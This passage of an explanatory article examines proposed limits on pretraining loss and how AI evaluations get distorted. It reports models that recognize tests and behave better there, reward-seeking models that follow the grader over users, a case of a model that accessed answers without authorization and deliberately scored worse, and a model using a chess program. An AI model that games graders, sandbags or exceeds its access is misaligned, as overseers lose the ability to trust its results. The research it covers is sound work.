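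Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. Several people at OpenAI answered Manheim's criticism by saying that the adjustment was easy and that Pachocki hadn't proposed a specific formula. Larsen and colleagues also consider the problem minor, because a third party could prepare one dataset for testing every company's models.

Loss's detachment from other evaluations is a more serious obstacle to forecasting. A developer can tell from loss that a model is generally stronger, but not whether it can break into a network. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Without such predictions, choosing a limit of 0.70 over 0.75 is largely guesswork.

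### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing his company's loss curve and his objections. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to using it as a limit is that developers measure it before reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results.

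In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports the figures Kaplan uses to support this. He combined OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The table's last column adds Epoch AI's public scores.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
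| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

The two indices use different benchmarks but agree to within about 2 points, so Kaplan's argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's private tests. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores about 18 points higher on the public index. By Epoch AI's rough conversion of 5 points per doubling, o3's time horizon is about 12 times as long. A limit on loss set anywhere between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

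Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Faisal reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

Pretraining loss can fail to track capability for years. Mowshowitz notes that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. During that period, OpenAI's models learned to reason at length, and the public ECI score rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 153 for GPT-5.2.

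Kaplan also argues that companies could shift the figure through their choice of training setup and test format. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman similarly objects that he expects a developer could easily worsen a model's perplexity with little effect on the abilities the developer cares about. Manheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thinks pretraining perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives. Both could be right, since every proxy in this field can be manipulated to some degree and what matters in practice is how easily an auditor would notice.

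Kaplan's remaining objection is that even if companies reported their losses honestly, they might respond to a limit by pretraining smaller models and relying more on reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this would be a causal failure, because companies would keep loss above the limit while capabilities kept rising by other means.

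These objections are strongest against a limit on loss alone. Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with "other measurements". Kaplan, who doesn't oppose coordination, would replace a single loss limit with three measures: a capability index calculated once all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how heavily to rely on loss.

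### Qualified support from the AI Futures Project

Larsen, Lifland and Westover belong to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. They analyzed a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They think it would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development.

One of their worries is what they call overhang, the unused methods that accumulate if a limit stops companies from training stronger models but not from finding better methods. Someone could steal these methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ends and quickly reach roughly where it would have been without the limit. Most ways of slowing AI have a version of this problem, including delays before companies use new models. Pachocki's limit would create somewhat less overhang than a cap on all capabilities,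 because it lets companies keep improving models after pretraining.

That same freedom could make the cap on perplexity ineffective. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models could become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. Those models could then help build more capable ones despite the cap.

They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party enforces it. They think a temporary delay is worthwhile unless the later catch-up does more harm than the delay did good, and that companies could add further limits once a standard existed. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted the buildup of unused methods.

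### When the model responds to the test

Models, as well as people, can distort a measure. A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it recognizes that it is being tested, and it may then behave differently in the test than in use.

A model can appear safer simply because it has become better at recognizing tests. Suppose a model causes harm in 10% of risky situations, but never when it recognizes that it is being tested. If it recognizes 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a failure rate of 2%. If the next version recognizes 95% but otherwise behaves the same, the measured rate will fall by three quarters, to 0.5%, even though the model is just as dangerous in use.

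Training can produce this kind of behavior without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated program, scores the model's outputs. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave the same whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so an ordinary test can't tell them apart.

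Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking its explicit promise to be honest.

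The researchers used an early and a late checkpoint from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise in about 300 runs per condition.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

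If both checkpoints recognized an honesty test as one that rewards honesty, the late one would break 9% of its promises and the early one 24%. In work where they believed that only finishing counted, the late one would break 87% and the early one 40%. A developer who used the honesty test to choose between them would therefore pick the late checkpoint, even though it would break more promises in that kind of work.

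The exact percentages depend on the method as well as the models. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate below its normal level, possibly because they made honesty more salient. But Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers. When the documents gave two other parties conflicting preferences, the effect changed little during training. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had become more responsive to everything in the documents.

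Training that explicitly rewards cheating on tests makes a model's behavior depend more on its belief about the grader. Changing that belief moved behavior by an average of 33 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and by 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained to cheat.

The result may not apply to every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect did not appear. This was a small project from a training course, and Olmo's training may differ from o3's in ways that matter, but the finding is evidence against assuming that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

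Researchers can't yet say which features of training determine the outcome. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. If the framework works well, developers could adjust the training itself instead of relying on a test that a reward-seeking model will pass.

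Models can also distort a test meant to detect reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which a model read in the prompt that the user's and grader's preferences conflicted, took this for a test, and sided with the user because it expected graders to reward that. They therefore changed the model's beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

Sandbagging distorts measures of capability in the opposite direction. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This single case shows that a low score can reflect a decision instead of a lack of ability, though it doesn't show how common this is. The possibility matters most for tests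 that developers use to rule out danger.

### Keeping a measure useful

Manheim (2020) argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that some distortion is unavoidable whenever people use metrics to steer a system. The available remedies can therefore only reduce the distortion or reveal it sooner, and the evidence that they work is uneven.

Using several measures at once has the clearest support, because Kaplan's figures show that loss and a capability index fail in different cases. If a developer had required a full evaluation for any model with a log-perplexity below 0.89 or an index above 145, the first condition would have caught GPT-4.5 and the second would have caught o3. Either condition alone would have missed one of the two models. Lorica suggests also tracking AI's share of the labor that goes into building new models, and whether people's ability to monitor AI is improving.

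Adding measures helps less when they share a weakness. A model that recognized tests could distort a trait score, a red-teaming result and a capability index at once. Pretraining loss is probably less vulnerable, since it measures the model's predictions before later training makes it act as an assistant. That is a reason to keep it among the measures despite Kaplan's objections.

Using a capability index as a limit would also change companies' incentives. Companies now advertise high benchmark scores, so they have good reason to get the best performance they can. If a high score meant a delay, they would have a reason to try less hard. The index's good forecasting record comes from a period when companies wanted high scores.

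Secret test items stop developers from training on the questions, by accident or on purpose. OpenAI's withheld code is an example. But outsiders can't check a private dataset or repeat the measurement. Secrecy also doesn't prevent evaluation awareness, because a model can recognize that a situation looks like a test even if it has never seen that test.

Replacing the items regularly creates a different problem, because small changes in wording can change the result. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which OpenAI's Astra played chess after being told that the test measured its own ability. Astra used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, Astra did not use the program in any of five attempts. With only five attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, but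 the drop from 20 out of 20 is too large to be chance.

The original result may therefore have come as much from a reasonable reading of an ambiguous instruction as from a tendency to cheat. An evaluator who replaced one version of this item with the other could mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in the model. Running old and new items on the same models before retiring the old ones would help tell the two apart.

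Fully evaluating a random sample of models makes it riskier for developers to manipulate the cheap test. If a regulator fully evaluates a random tenth of the models that pass the cheap test, a developer who manipulates the scores of ten models in a row has a 65% chance that at least one gets a full evaluation. If the full evaluation finds the problem only half the time, the chance of discovery drops to 40%. These are illustrative calculations, which assume that the developer can't predict which models the regulator will choose. Random selection also doesn't stop a model from recognizing the full evaluation as a test.

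For that problem, evaluators need access to more than the finished model. The study of o3 is good evidence for this, because Apollo Research and OpenAI had to get checkpoints from the middle of a training run and train copies of them further, which nobody could do through the public chat service. Apollo Research has since announced a pilot with OpenAI to work toward embedded evaluations, and Kaplan also proposes placing independent auditors inside companies.

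A limit on loss would need such auditors too. Larsen and colleagues would have them read the training algorithms and datasets, and possibly train the model further to bring out any abilities the company had hidden. They expect auditors to notice blatant manipulation but foresee unclear cases. A company might have good technical reasons to change how its model splits text into tokens, or to train it on something other than predicting the next token, and either change could also raise the model's measured perplexity. Giving auditors access won't settle such cases unless the rules define in advance what counts as manipulation.

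Open models also allow outside checking. The attempt to replicate the o3 result on Olmo was possible because Olmo's developer had published its checkpoints, and vigji released the code, training documents and results from the attempt. But this doesn't help with the strongest models, whose developers keep their checkpoints private.

Even a measure that nobody has manipulated needs regular re-validation, because training methods change. On a line drawn through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which don't reason at length before answering, the index rises by about 10 points as log-perplexity falls by 0.03. That line predicts an index of about 128 for o3, which is more than 20 points too low. The prediction failed because OpenAI had found a different way to improve its models, not because anyone manipulated the figures. Safety scores can change in the same way, which is apparently why sycophancy's correlation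 with capability reversed between 2024 and 2026.

Benchmarks also become less informative as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that leading scores on MMLU rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93% legitimately. Forecasting curves become outdated too. Leading models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since late 2024, so a year-old curve may already have to extrapolate about 14 points beyond its data.

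Checking whether a proxy still works requires new full evaluations, preferably of randomly chosen models. If a proxy once correlated at 0.8 with the target and 20 new evaluations give a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77. That barely excludes 0.8, so 20 evaluations are just enough to show that the proxy has deteriorated. They would cost about $190,000 at PaperBench's price of about $9,500 each. Twenty separate biology trials at $1.9 million each would cost $38 million, though testing several models in one trial would be much cheaper. Proxies for human uplift will therefore probably go unchecked the longest.
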